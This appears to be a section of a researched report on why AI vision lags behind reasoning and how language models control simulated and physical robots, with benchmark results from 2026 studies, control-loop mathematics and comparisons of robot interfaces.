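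The model also has to tell the hands apart. At 2:20, the hour hand points to 70 degrees and the minute hand to 120. Someone who confuses them will read about 4:12, an error of nearly two hours. Apart from the hands' length and thickness, the only sign of the mistake is that at 4:12 the hour hand should be at about 126 degrees rather than 120. A careful reader could check for this, but only by measuring both angles precisely, which is already the difficult part.

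To work out a room's size and layout from a video, a model has to combine many views. *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test with over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. Some questions ask for a measurement, such as the size of a room or the distance between two pieces of furniture. Others ask about layout, such as whether the stove would be to the left or right of someone standing at the fridge and facing the table. People averaged 79%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 45%. People made few errors on layout and were far ahead of the model there. The gap was much narrower on measurements, presumably because most people aren't good at estimating meters by eye either. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, so its overall score is weak evidence about the models of December 2026, and the pattern of errors is more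 informative.

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can see small differences between pictures in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They collected 150 pairs of similar pictures and asked the same question about both, such as which way a dog is facing or whether a truck's door is open. A model had to answer correctly for both pictures to get credit, so random guessing would earn 25%. People scored 95.7%, while GPT-4 with vision scored 38.7%.

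More recent tests suggest rapid progress. Roboflow, which sells computer vision software, runs a benchmark of five visual tasks. GPT-6 Astra averages 83.4% on it, compared with 72.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market by July 2026. *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released* (Skalski, 2026), a Roboflow blog post from that month, had already described finding objects in a picture as a former weak point that had become usable.

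GPT-6 Astra can identify what is in an image but be imprecise about where it is. Roboflow reports that, on text in images, the model scored 95.9% for copying out the text and 75.5% for marking its location. The two tasks may use different scoring rules, and each figure comes from one run at low reasoning effort, but the lower score for location is consistent with OpenAI's own warning about exact positions.

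### Why sight lags behind reasoning

Lost resolution explains some errors, but it can't account for most of the failures described here. If software shrinks a page until the digits blur together, the model has to guess, and both companies advise users to send clear, legible images. But the clock hands and the dogs were large enough for anyone to see. In the depth test, success rose from 47.5% to 60% when the model received a few numbers about the camera, with no increase in image resolution. That result is uncertain with so few attempts, but it is hard to explain if the pictures were simply too coarse.

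A second explanation is that many vision encoders were trained to match pictures with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It was trained on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Training adjusted the weights until each picture's vector was close to the vector of its own text and far from those of other texts. An encoder trained this way becomes good at recognizing what captions mention. People write "my dog at the beach" and rarely add that the dog is facing left, so keeping that detail does little to help the encoder match pictures to text.

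Tong and colleagues designed their test to check this. They searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP treated as almost identical but that a second encoder, trained on images without any text, could easily tell apart. GPT-4 and other models did badly on questions about these pairs. Adding the second encoder's vectors to an open model improved its answers to such questions. This is good evidence about the models of 2024, but it's unclear whether it applies to current models, because the companies don't disclose how they train the encoders in them.

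A related problem with the training pictures may make clocks hard for models to read. Watch advertisements traditionally show the hands at about ten past ten, and captions for photographs of station clocks hardly ever give the time. A model could therefore be trained on millions of pictures of clocks and get very little practice at reading them.

The third explanation is that models encode space weakly. A patch's position enters the network as one vector among many, and nothing in the design forces the model to build a consistent map of the scene. Yang and colleagues asked models to mark the objects from a video on a small grid. The models positioned nearby objects fairly well relative to each other but did worse as the distance between objects grew, as if they had many local maps and no overall one. Having a model draw such a grid before answering improved its accuracy on relative-distance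 questions by ten percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra's depth estimates show that a late-2026 model can recover real distances from pictures, so the spatial information is there. The difficulty seems to be extracting it precisely enough and combining it with everything else. Of the three explanations, this one probably fits current models best, but it is also the vaguest and the hardest to test from outside the model.

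Thinking for longer seems to do little to help models recover this information. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning effort helped Gemini 4 Carbon far less with pictures than with mathematics. Yang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step didn't improve their scores on VSI-Bench. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to estimate the depth of objects before moving, it succeeded 25 times out of 40, compared with 24 without that instruction.

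This is probably because a reasoning trace consists of text. In a long addition, the trace contains every digit the model needs, and a later line can expose a mistake in an earlier one. With a picture, the model must first put what it shows into words. If it writes "the short hand points just past the 4" when it is the long hand, the calculation that follows can be correct and still give the wrong time. The image tokens stay in the context window, so the model can consult them again, but the encoder's flaws remain in them. Developers have also had more opportunity to train long reasoning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, than on the contents of photographs.

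The grid helped where ordinary reasoning didn't because it made the model write down positions, which it could then compare. A harness that lets the model crop and enlarge part of an image can also help, because the enlarged crop produces new tokens with detail that the first version had lost. This works for a blurred digit but does less for a clock whose hands were already sharp.

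## How a language model controls a robot

A language model outputs only text, so it controls a robot by writing commands that other software turns into movement. The results depend heavily on how much of the work that software does. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could not make a simulated robot dog stand up when it set the force of every motor, but could steer the dog through simple surroundings when a separate program handled the walking.

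### One pass through the control loop

Suppose a robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper has to put a plate on a stove. The harness first sends the model the instruction, pictures from one or more cameras, and the robot's own measurements, such as its joint angles and how far the gripper is open. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra images from an overview camera and from a camera on each wrist of a simulated two-armed robot.

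The model finds the plate in the pictures and writes where the gripper should go. A full target has three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for the fingers. Writing "pick up the plate" wouldn't work in this setup, because no other part of the system can recognize a plate.

Motors turn joints, so another program has to convert the gripper target into joint angles. This calculation is called inverse kinematics, and it is easiest to follow for an arm with two joints that moves in a vertical plane. If the upper arm has length L₁ and the forearm has length L₂, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow angle θ₂ put the gripper at:

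x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Inverse kinematics starts from x and y and works back to the angles. Squaring the two lines and adding them gives the elbow:

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − L₁² − L₂²) / (2 L₁ L₂)

Suppose both parts of the arm are 40 centimeters long and the target is 56.6 centimeters away at shoulder height. The right-hand side is then zero, so the elbow has to bend by 90 degrees. It can sit either 28 centimeters above the shoulder or 28 centimeters below it, where it may hit the kitchen counter. An arm with seven joints usually has a continuous range of solutions, much as a person can keep a hand flat on a table and still swing the elbow. The software picks one solution, and a model that writes only gripper targets does not directly control which one.

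A controller then drives each motor toward its angle. A simple version uses this rule:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) − D × joint speed

Torque is turning force, and K and D are constants. The first term pulls the joint toward its target like a spring, and the second slows the joint so it doesn't overshoot. This loop has to run quickly. On the robot in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026), new gripper targets arrive 30 times a second and the joint controller runs 300 times a second.

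After the movement, the harness takes new pictures and the model writes its next command. If the gripper missed the object, the model can try again. Yao and colleagues' prompt recommends checking the grasp by closing the gripper while the arm is still, lifting the gripper one centimeter, and seeing whether the object rises with it.

The model can detect a slipping plate only after the robot finishes the movement, and GPT-6 Astra's median command in the tests lasted 1.6 seconds of simulated time.

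### What the model has to supply

Gripper targets are only one way to connect a model to a robot. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) classifies the options by what the model writes and how that output reaches the motors. The table classifies the six most common interfaces the same way.

| Interface | The model supplies | Other software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A turning force for every joint, updated constantly | Almost nothing |
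| Joint angles | An angle for every joint | Joint controllers |
| End-effector targets | Where the gripper should be and whether it is open | Inverse kinematics, the path between targets, joint controllers |
| Control program | Code that turns sensor readings into commands | A computer that runs the code, often with ready-made movement functions |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | A simulator and a training algorithm, which produce a policy |
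| Pretrained policy | Instructions, corrections and the decision to step in | A trained network that generates the movements |

Setting torques is hard even when the arm should stay still. If the arm weighs two kilograms and its center of mass is 40 centimeters out from the shoulder, the shoulder motor needs about 7.8 newton-meters to hold it up. The required torque changes whenever the arm extends or picks up a plate, and if the model is late with the next value, the arm sags or swings.

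Joint angles remove this problem because the controller compensates for the weight. The model still has to do the geometry, and small errors add up. With the arm extended 80 centimeters, a one-degree error at the shoulder moves the gripper 1.4 centimeters.

With end-effector targets, software works out the geometry, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that these targets also transfer more easily between robots. But the software then also controls the arm's posture and has to avoid collisions. In *PhysEvo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a sorting task with such targets and 100 with joint angles. In one run, the software had folded the arm into a posture that got in the way. The comparison used only two attempts per interface, which is enough to show that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how often it occurs. Yao and colleagues also found that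 in 31 of 510 attempts, a wrist spun by 90 degrees or more in less than a second as it moved to the pose GPT-6 Astra had requested, which could damage a real robot.

Switching a model to a new robot takes further work even when both robots accept gripper targets. If the new gripper has a different shape, the same movement can press a plate harder or at a different angle. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, list what engineers may still have to do for each new body: match the commands to its controllers, calibrate it, get it to make stable contact, and make sure it can stop safely and recover. They argue that papers on robot models rarely report this work and that few treat safe stopping and recovery as a central problem.

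A control program can react much faster than the model that wrote it, because the model doesn't have to run again at every step. But the program handles only the situations its code covers. Some systems reduce this problem by having the model write requirements and a solver work out the movements. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ReKep, in which the model might write that a teapot's spout must stay aligned with a cup. If someone moves the cup, the solver finds a new path without running the model again.

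With reinforcement learning, the language model sets the reward that defines success, and a training algorithm improves a policy by trial and error in simulation. The policy, not the language model, commands the robot. A badly chosen reward can ruin the result. For instance, a policy rewarded for the height of a robot's body may learn to jump when the designer wanted it to stand.

### Anthropic's tests

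In the study, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several generations of Claude. The tests used simple balancing problems, a simulated seven-joint arm, a humanoid with 29 joints and a robot dog with 12. They also ran a few informal trials with a real robot dog.

Each model used the arm to attempt 40 kitchen tasks, five times each. The model wrote changes in the gripper's position and orientation, and received new pictures and force readings after every movement. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of their attempts. Claude Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes out of 200. It touched and gripped objects less often than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and adjustments along the way. Newer models generally got further before failing.

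A small aid raised Mythos Preview's success on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could move a red cross over the picture from the gripper's camera and get the name and distance of the object under it. Depth maps and colored outlines of objects had almost no effect for Mythos Preview, perhaps because it still had to find the relevant spot in them, though depth maps may have helped GPT-6 Astra a little.

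No model got the humanoid to stand up from the ground. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did better with the robot dog, writing Python programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But Opus 4.6 never got the dog to stand when its starting positions included lying on its back.

The models could also train their own policies, with up to four hours for the legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview did this best. On the simple balancing problems, however, nearly all models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program directly. Training can fail in more ways, since a poor reward or schedule can spoil a policy even if everything else is right.

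For navigation, the researchers gave the models a pretrained walking policy that accepted a speed and a turning rate. Mythos Preview did best, scoring 54 points out of 100 across eleven tasks such as finding a marked table or getting through a maze. Telling the model which way the robot was facing, in degrees, improved the score for every model and setting tested. The models had trouble keeping track of where the robot was, and the compass heading helped more than most of the extra pictures.

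The trials with the real robot dog produced similar mistakes. No model completed a full lap of an office corridor using only the camera. Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can and judged it to be safely to the left, but then walked the robot into it and dragged the can a couple of meters. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

### Too slow to balance

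The scores for balancing and standing also depend on pauses in the simulation. Berman and colleagues stopped the simulator while the model worked out each command, because the models were too slow to control the robot in real time. They estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 decisions a second. Without a reasoning trace, the models made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is at least 200 times too slow.

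A rough calculation shows why balance can't wait. A stiff body that starts to tip over behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and while the angle is small, its lean grows as:

lean after t seconds = initial lean × cosh(t × √(g / h))

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared, h is the height of the center of mass, and cosh is a function that soon grows almost exponentially. If h is 70 centimeters, a lean of one degree grows by only a tenth of a percent in 12 milliseconds, which a small correction can undo. After one second the lean reaches 21 degrees, and the robot would be on the floor before the fastest model issued its first command.

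An arm bolted to a table can hold still while the model responds, so the researchers didn't pause the simulator for it. The wait still makes the arm tedious to use. In their logs, a turn with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds without reasoning, and a turn with high reasoning effort took 15 to 60 seconds. If each movement takes one ten-second turn, moving a plate to the stove in thirty movements takes five minutes.

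Newer models don't necessarily decide faster. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team had GPT-6 Astra write detailed walking motions for a humanoid. Each call had to produce 1,625 numbers describing half a second of movement, and took 39.86 seconds on average. Thirty seconds of simulated motion needed 250 calls, or about 2.8 hours. A specialized planner took about 0.08 seconds per call.

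The usual solution is to leave fast decisions to other software. In the Galbot Team's other humanoid tests, GPT-6 Astra chose a walking speed and direction or a few body positions. A pretrained controller coordinated the body 50 times a second, and lower-level joint controllers ran 500 times a second.

The model can also prepare the next command while the robot is still carrying out the last one. Wu, Liao and colleagues tested this in *Embo-Harness* (2026), using GPT-6 Astra on 20 simulated arm tasks with three attempts at each. The success rate fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. The drop is only four attempts out of 60, but they also observed that the model had trouble predicting where the arm would be when the new command took effect.

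### Knowing where to move and how

Wu and colleagues used the same 20 tasks to test whether GPT-6 Astra's skill with a robot arm comes from knowledge of how arms move or mainly from judging where things are. They changed only the kind of command the model had to write.

| What GPT-6 Astra wrote | Success |
|---|---|
| Joint angles, inverse kinematics allowed | 43.3% |
| Changes in joint angles, inverse kinematics allowed | 48.3% |
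| Joint angles, no inverse kinematics | 20.0% |
| Changes in joint angles, no inverse kinematics | 16.7% |
| Gripper target a short way ahead | 43.3% |
| Change in gripper pose | 45.0% |
| Final gripper destination | 50.0% |

Joint commands worked as well as gripper targets only when the model could use inverse kinematics, which means calculating joint angles from a gripper target. It usually wrote a program to do this, and wrote the angles directly in only about 30% of cases, mostly for simple or repeated movements. When the researchers ruled out inverse kinematics, success fell by more than half. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas the small advantage of naming the final destination could be.

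GPT-6 Astra also did worse when it had to specify the path in more detail. It succeeded 58.3% of the time when it gave one target and software filled in the eight steps leading to it, but 40.0% of the time when it had to write all eight steps itself. It moved the gripper about the same distance whether a command covered 4 steps or 30, so with 30 steps the arm moved slowly and could run out of time.

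Wu and colleagues infer that the model relies more on judging positions in space than on knowledge of joints and trajectories. Consistent with this, sharper images reduced its average error in locating objects from 14.1 to 9.1 centimeters and raised task success from 65.0% to 83.3%.

The experiment is less conclusive about what the model knows about motion. Finding seven joint angles without a solver takes a lot of trigonometry, so part of the drop may come from weak calculation. Wu and colleagues say the drop may reflect difficulty with writing the numbers, and that the model may still use some knowledge of motion when it chooses a target. Even without inverse kinematics, the model had a success rate of 20%.

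The model's spatial judgement is also imprecise. Even with the sharpest images and highest reasoning effort tested, half of its position estimates were off by more than 7 centimeters, while the gripper opens only 8.5 centimeters wide. The arm often missed on its first try and succeeded after corrections. A wrist camera helps with these corrections by providing a closer view as the gripper approaches. Without it, success fell from 65% to 30%.

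### Supervising a vision-language-action model

If a language model is better at choosing targets than at producing movements, it makes sense to pair it with a network trained on movements, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA). Qin and colleagues explain that developers usually build a VLA by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it on recordings of robots. Each recording pairs camera images and an instruction with the motions that followed.

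VLAs produce motions in two main ways. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each movement into small intervals and treat each interval as a token, so they generate a motion token by token, much as a language model writes a sentence. Others, such as π0.5, add a part to the network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth series of positions. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) points out that a frontier model controlling a robot directly has no such part and writes the numbers for a motion as ordinary text.

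In the tests by Yao and colleagues, π0.5 planned 50 steps at a time and made a new plan every second. It had learned from 6,600 demonstrations of the test tasks, but it was poor at combining those tasks. It failed all ten attempts to put a bookmark and then a pen on the same open book, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten.

A language model supervising a VLA could in principle combine the strengths of both. Berman and colleagues had a VLA called MolmoAct propose each arm movement, which the language model could accept, change or replace. Every language model did far better on the 40 kitchen tasks this way than by moving the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct working alone. Mythos Preview fell further short of MolmoAct than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode good proposals more often.

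MolmoAct could not complete any of three additional tasks on its own, but supervision helped a little. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had some successes, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share, although each model had only 36 attempts. Mythos Preview's habit of overriding MolmoAct had lowered its score on the familiar tasks but probably helped on these. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about equally often on the familiar and additional tasks, so they apparently couldn't tell when a task was beyond MolmoAct's ability.

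GPT-6 Astra had similar trouble. In the best version of Wu and colleagues' harness, it completed 90.0% of attempts without a VLA. When it could choose at each step between acting itself and using a VLA, it left most movements to the VLA, including ones the VLA did badly, and success fell to 58.3%. When the VLA proposed each movement and GPT-6 Astra adjusted it, success was 96.7%. That gain over working without a VLA is only four attempts out of 60 and could be chance, but the drop to 58.3% is much too large to be.

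Passing control between a language model and a VLA can also cause failures. When GPT-6 Astra could call on π0.5 in the tests by Yao and colleagues, overall success rose from 46.7% to 53.0%, but 59 attempts that had succeeded without π0.5 failed. After π0.5 had picked something up, GPT-6 Astra's next command often moved one arm and left out the instruction to keep the other arm's gripper closed. This happened 338 times, and in 17% of those cases the robot lost its grip or GPT-6 Astra reported some other disruption within two commands.

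## How well language models controlled robots in 2026

In Anthropic's July 2026 study, the best language model succeeded in 5.5% of its attempts at kitchen tasks with a simulated robot arm. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, and by mid-October several teams had tested it on simulated and physical robots. Its success rates ranged from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the task, how many steps the model could take, what help it had, and whether the environment paused while it computed its next move.

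### First place on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls, folding clothes and plugging in a charger. Its public leaderboard ranks policies trained on robot data. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three general-purpose language models on the simulated version without giving them any demonstrations. They compared the models with the 40 policies on the leaderboard as of September 10.

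The models controlled the robot by writing gripper targets, with no trained policy in between. Each attempt was limited to 100 model calls and ended sooner if the robot used up the benchmark's step budget.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 attempts, 50 at each task. The best trained policy, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%. With the same harness as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92% of a smaller set of 420. The harness alone therefore doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's result, which is weak evidence about language models in general.

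The overall score is the average of five groups of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely across them. The table includes G0.5, the next trained policy after DM0.5.

| Group | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (standard and randomized scenes) | 12 | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long sequences | 8 | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
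| Memory | 6 | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 42 | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

First place depends on the eight open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. RoboDojo supplies no demonstrations for these tasks, so the trained policies had no examples to learn from. The winner's lead is therefore limited to one kind of difficulty, but it still matters because handling requests nobody has demonstrated is a large part of what people want from a general-purpose model.

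GPT-6 Astra's largest leads over the trained policies were mostly on tasks that require understanding meaning. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange the largest number and 40% of attempts to solve an equation, while no trained policy got above 5% on either. Understanding meaning doesn't fully explain its advantage, because it also succeeded in 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped block, where the best trained policy managed 0.7%.

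On other tasks, G0.5 did better than GPT-6 Astra. G0.5 built a tower in 79% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 2%. In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. The difference was clearest on a task based on the tile game mahjong, where G0.5 succeeded in 90% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra failed all 50. In a recorded attempt, GPT-6 Astra picked out the correct tile to match its opponent's but still didn't complete the task.

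The comparison is not quite even. The language models, unlike the trained policies, received a written description of each task and of how the benchmark awards partial credit. But they had no depth camera, and they could only name a target and wait for the arm to reach it, which works poorly for pouring a liquid or catching something on a conveyor belt. Zhang and colleagues say that their test can't separate the effects of these interface limits from the limits of the models themselves.

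The researchers also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could recover from interference with its control. They took eight scenes in which it had picked up the right object and then disturbed the pictures or the movements. It succeeded in all eight with every picture upside down and in six with every picture mirrored. When software shifted each movement by a random distance, 10 centimeters on average, it still succeeded in three. The samples are tiny, and nobody ran a trained policy under the same disturbances, but the results suggest that the model detects where the arm has ended up and corrects for it. If so, it should benefit from having more steps.

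### Ten times the steps

Cai, Wu and colleagues raised success on the same simulated tasks to 81.9% by changing two conditions (*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, 2026).

First, GPT-6 Astra studied ten successful recordings of each task before the test. The open-ended tasks have no recordings, so for those it studied the recordings of the other 34 tasks. From the recordings it prepared a package of notes, reference movements, pictures of good grasps, small programs and recovery procedures. The package and the model's weights stayed fixed during the test. Second, an attempt unfinished at the standard step limit could continue to ten times that limit. The team ran five attempts per task, or 210 in all.

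| Group | Success, standard steps | Success, up to ten times the steps | Average minutes per attempt, up to ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 28.3% | 75.0% | 329 |
| Precision | 15.0% | 87.5% | 198 |
| Long sequences | 20.0% | 90.0% | 196 |
| Memory | 70.0% | 96.7% | 30 |
| Open-ended instructions | 15.0% | 67.5% | 227 |
| All 42 tasks | 27.6% | 81.9% | 217 |

The 27.6% score, not the 81.9%, is comparable with the leaderboard, where every policy ran with the standard step budget. With the same averaging over tasks, GPT-6 Astra's earlier run without recordings scored 23.1%, and Awomo-0.5, a trained policy that had joined the leaderboard by October, scored 30.6%. On equal steps, a specialised policy had therefore retaken the lead from direct control within about a month.

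A combined system did better than either model alone. Cai and colleagues submitted a leaderboard entry in which the VLA π0.5 proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra, with its notes, accepted or changed them. The entry scored 49.2%, while π0.5 alone scored about 7% in their tests.

The 81.9% result shows that most of GPT-6 Astra's failures on RoboDojo happened because the model was unreliable and slow, not because it lacked the ability. It went from no successes in 50 attempts to five out of five on the mahjong task, on plugging in a charger and on inserting tubes into a rack. About three quarters of the attempts that had failed at the standard budget succeeded when the robot could continue.

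The recordings' contribution is less clear. In a separate comparison on RoboDojo at the standard budget, they raised success from 15.6% to 29.7%. But Zhang and colleagues had found that, over 340 matched attempts, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the prompt included one demonstration as pictures and positions, and to 12.9% when it described the demonstration in words.

The two findings probably conflict because the demonstrations were used differently. A single example from another arrangement of the table may lead the model to reach for where the object was in that example. Ten examples, studied in advance and turned into programs and checks, make it easier to tell what stays the same between arrangements. The results on the open-ended tasks, where the notes came from other tasks, fit this explanation. Success at the standard budget was 15%, compared with 31% in the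 run without demonstrations. But 15% is only six successes out of 40, and the two teams used somewhat different interfaces.

An attempt took an average of 55 minutes and 12.5 million tokens at the standard budget, and 217 minutes and 38.6 million tokens at the extended budget. The longer attempts cost about $39 each by the team's rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens. For most of that time, the simulator was paused while the model computed. RoboDojo's standard budgets allow between 8 and 76 seconds of motion, so even ten times as much is under 13 minutes. The hardest tasks took much longer than average. Five attempts to put away a laptop and headphones averaged nearly 19 hours each, and all of them failed.

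A model can't undo every mistake by taking more steps. In one pouring attempt, the cup tipped over early and the liquid ran across the table. GPT-6 Astra stood the cup up again and kept pouring, but the attempt had already failed.

There was almost no room for improvement when the recordings closely matched the test. GPT-6 Astra completed 98.3% of 800 attempts at altered versions of the LIBERO kitchen tasks that Anthropic had used in July. The newer model also had notes from earlier practice, and software that converted a point in a picture into a position in space, so the improvement between July and October did not come from the model alone.

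### Physical robots

Pausing a physical robot while a model computes has drawbacks, and a bad movement can break something. Zhang and colleagues started on RoboDojo's physical tasks but stopped because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt. The team kept recordings of 33 attempts at 12 tasks, and only one attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely. The sample is too selective to give a success rate, but it shows that a model that leads in simulation can still be unsafe when controlling a physical robot.

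The broadest comparison on physical robots is *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group Robocurve. The group tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one type of two-armed robot. The six tasks, all from RoboDojo, included putting objects in a safe, capping a pen and standing bottles upright. Each model had 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Software blocked movements beyond a set length, which may be one reason these tests could run to the end.

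The scores give partial credit. For example, putting all three objects in the safe but leaving it open earns 75%. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, at 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 48.3%. Complete success was common only in stacking bowls, which the five strongest models managed in at least 70% of attempts. In a total of 180 attempts at the bottle task, the nine models stood a single bottle upright six times and never stood up two. The bottles were near the limit of the robot's reach, which made the task harder than it sounds.

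The scoring has two weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the test, graded every attempt from video. Each attempt also kept its highest score even if the model later undid its work, which somewhat inflates the scores.

The strong and weak models differed mainly in efficiency. Leet and colleagues observed that all of them usually chose the right next step. But GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with mostly 32% to 39% for the stronger models. Bowls were also hard to detect because their walls are so thin that the gripper gives almost the same reading whether it holds one or not. The stronger models lifted the bowl slightly to check whether they had it. Weaker ones often misread the number and let go of a bowl they were already holding.

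The stronger models more often failed because of a single mistake they couldn't reverse, such as knocking the safe shut too early or squeezing the pen's curved lid so that it shot out of reach.

Scores rose quickly over the four months the test covers. To measure the trend, Leet and colleagues took only the models that set a record when they came out and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their scores:

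ln(score) = a + b × release date

doubling time = ln 2 / b

From July to October 2026, the score's estimated doubling time was 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. This is a weak basis for a forecast because the period covers little more than two doublings at most, and a score of 48% can double only once more before reaching the 100% limit. The newest models tested date from October, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

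Speed and cost also improved, though not in the same model. GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's fastest service completed 54 subtasks an hour, such as getting one object into the safe, at $4.51 each. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 per subtask but needed over four minutes for each. Gemini 4 Argon, the top scorer, completed seven an hour. It took so long to decide that the arms sometimes overheated from holding themselves up, which ended the attempt.

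### Why the physical results disagree

GPT-6 Astra did far better in another physical test. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used the same make of arm as Robocurve for tasks including assembly, throwing at a target and folding a towel. According to a summary by Leet and colleagues, the model succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups.

| Test | Conditions | Result |
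|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three types of arm; team stopped the tests after damage | 1 full success in 33 recorded attempts |
| Leet and colleagues | One type of robot, 40 actions per attempt | Best average score 48%, with partial credit |
| *Agent as Policy* | Same make of arm, model could write programs, tens of minutes per task | At least 80% success in seven of eight set-ups |
| Cai and colleagues | Eight robots, written guidance from people, usually up to 60 minutes | From 17 of 18 to 0 of 11, depending on the task |

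The difference probably comes from the choice of tasks, the programs and the time allowed, rather than from the models or the arms. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the weaker models in Robocurve's test, but in *Agent as Policy* both completed an assembly task every time, as GPT-6 Astra did, with arms of the same make. *Agent as Policy* let the models write Python code to calculate and send movements, and the work took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Robocurve's attempts took several minutes. Leet and colleagues accept that a larger action budget would almost certainly raise every model's completion rate, but they defend the limit because a robot that needs twenty minutes for a simple job is not much use. Both approaches are reasonable, since *Agent as Policy* measures what the models can do when given more time, and Robocurve measures what they can do at closer to a useful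 pace.

Success depends just as much on the task. In tests on physical robots, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra guidance written by people but no recordings. It moved rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts, folded cloth with one arm in two of four, and reached a target on a wheeled robot in nine of 23. It failed to insert a plug in all 11 attempts across three robots. A team that tests mostly pick-and-place will therefore report much better results than one that tests plug insertion.

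Human help can also determine whether a model succeeds. GPT-6 Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object with a pair of robotic hands. After people wrote a set of ready-made grasps for it, it succeeded three times out of three.

Extra time helped less on these robots than in simulation. When a gripper touched the table too hard, a protective stop usually ended the attempt. One finger motor reached 62°C after repeated attempts to grasp an object. On a humanoid, the model spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and one attempt to pick something up took more than an hour.

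### From the tabletop to real work

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built a benchmark called RoboWorld from simulated jobs rather than exercises such as capping a pen. They chose the jobs by the economic value of the physical actions involved. One task is to pour 150 milliliters of red wine without a drip running down the bottle. Another is to weld a bracket to a steel plate so that the joint passes a published welding standard.

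GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each failed all 25 test tasks, with three hours for each attempt. They made almost no progress, and the best average score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 25 easier tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 32%, GPT-6 Astra in 24% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 12%. The only success with a humanoid robot was by Claude Opus 5.5, which got the robot to kick a football into a goal, although the robot fell over while doing so.

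Aggarwal and Welleck set out to create tasks that current models can't solve, so the score of zero needs careful interpretation. AI agents wrote the tasks and used the failures of Claude models to adjust the difficulty. The checks establish that each necessary action, such as pulling the cap off a marker, is physically possible, but they don't require anyone to complete the whole job. The result shows that there is plenty of economically useful work these models can't do, but not how far they fall short, because there is no score from a person or a specialised robot for comparison.

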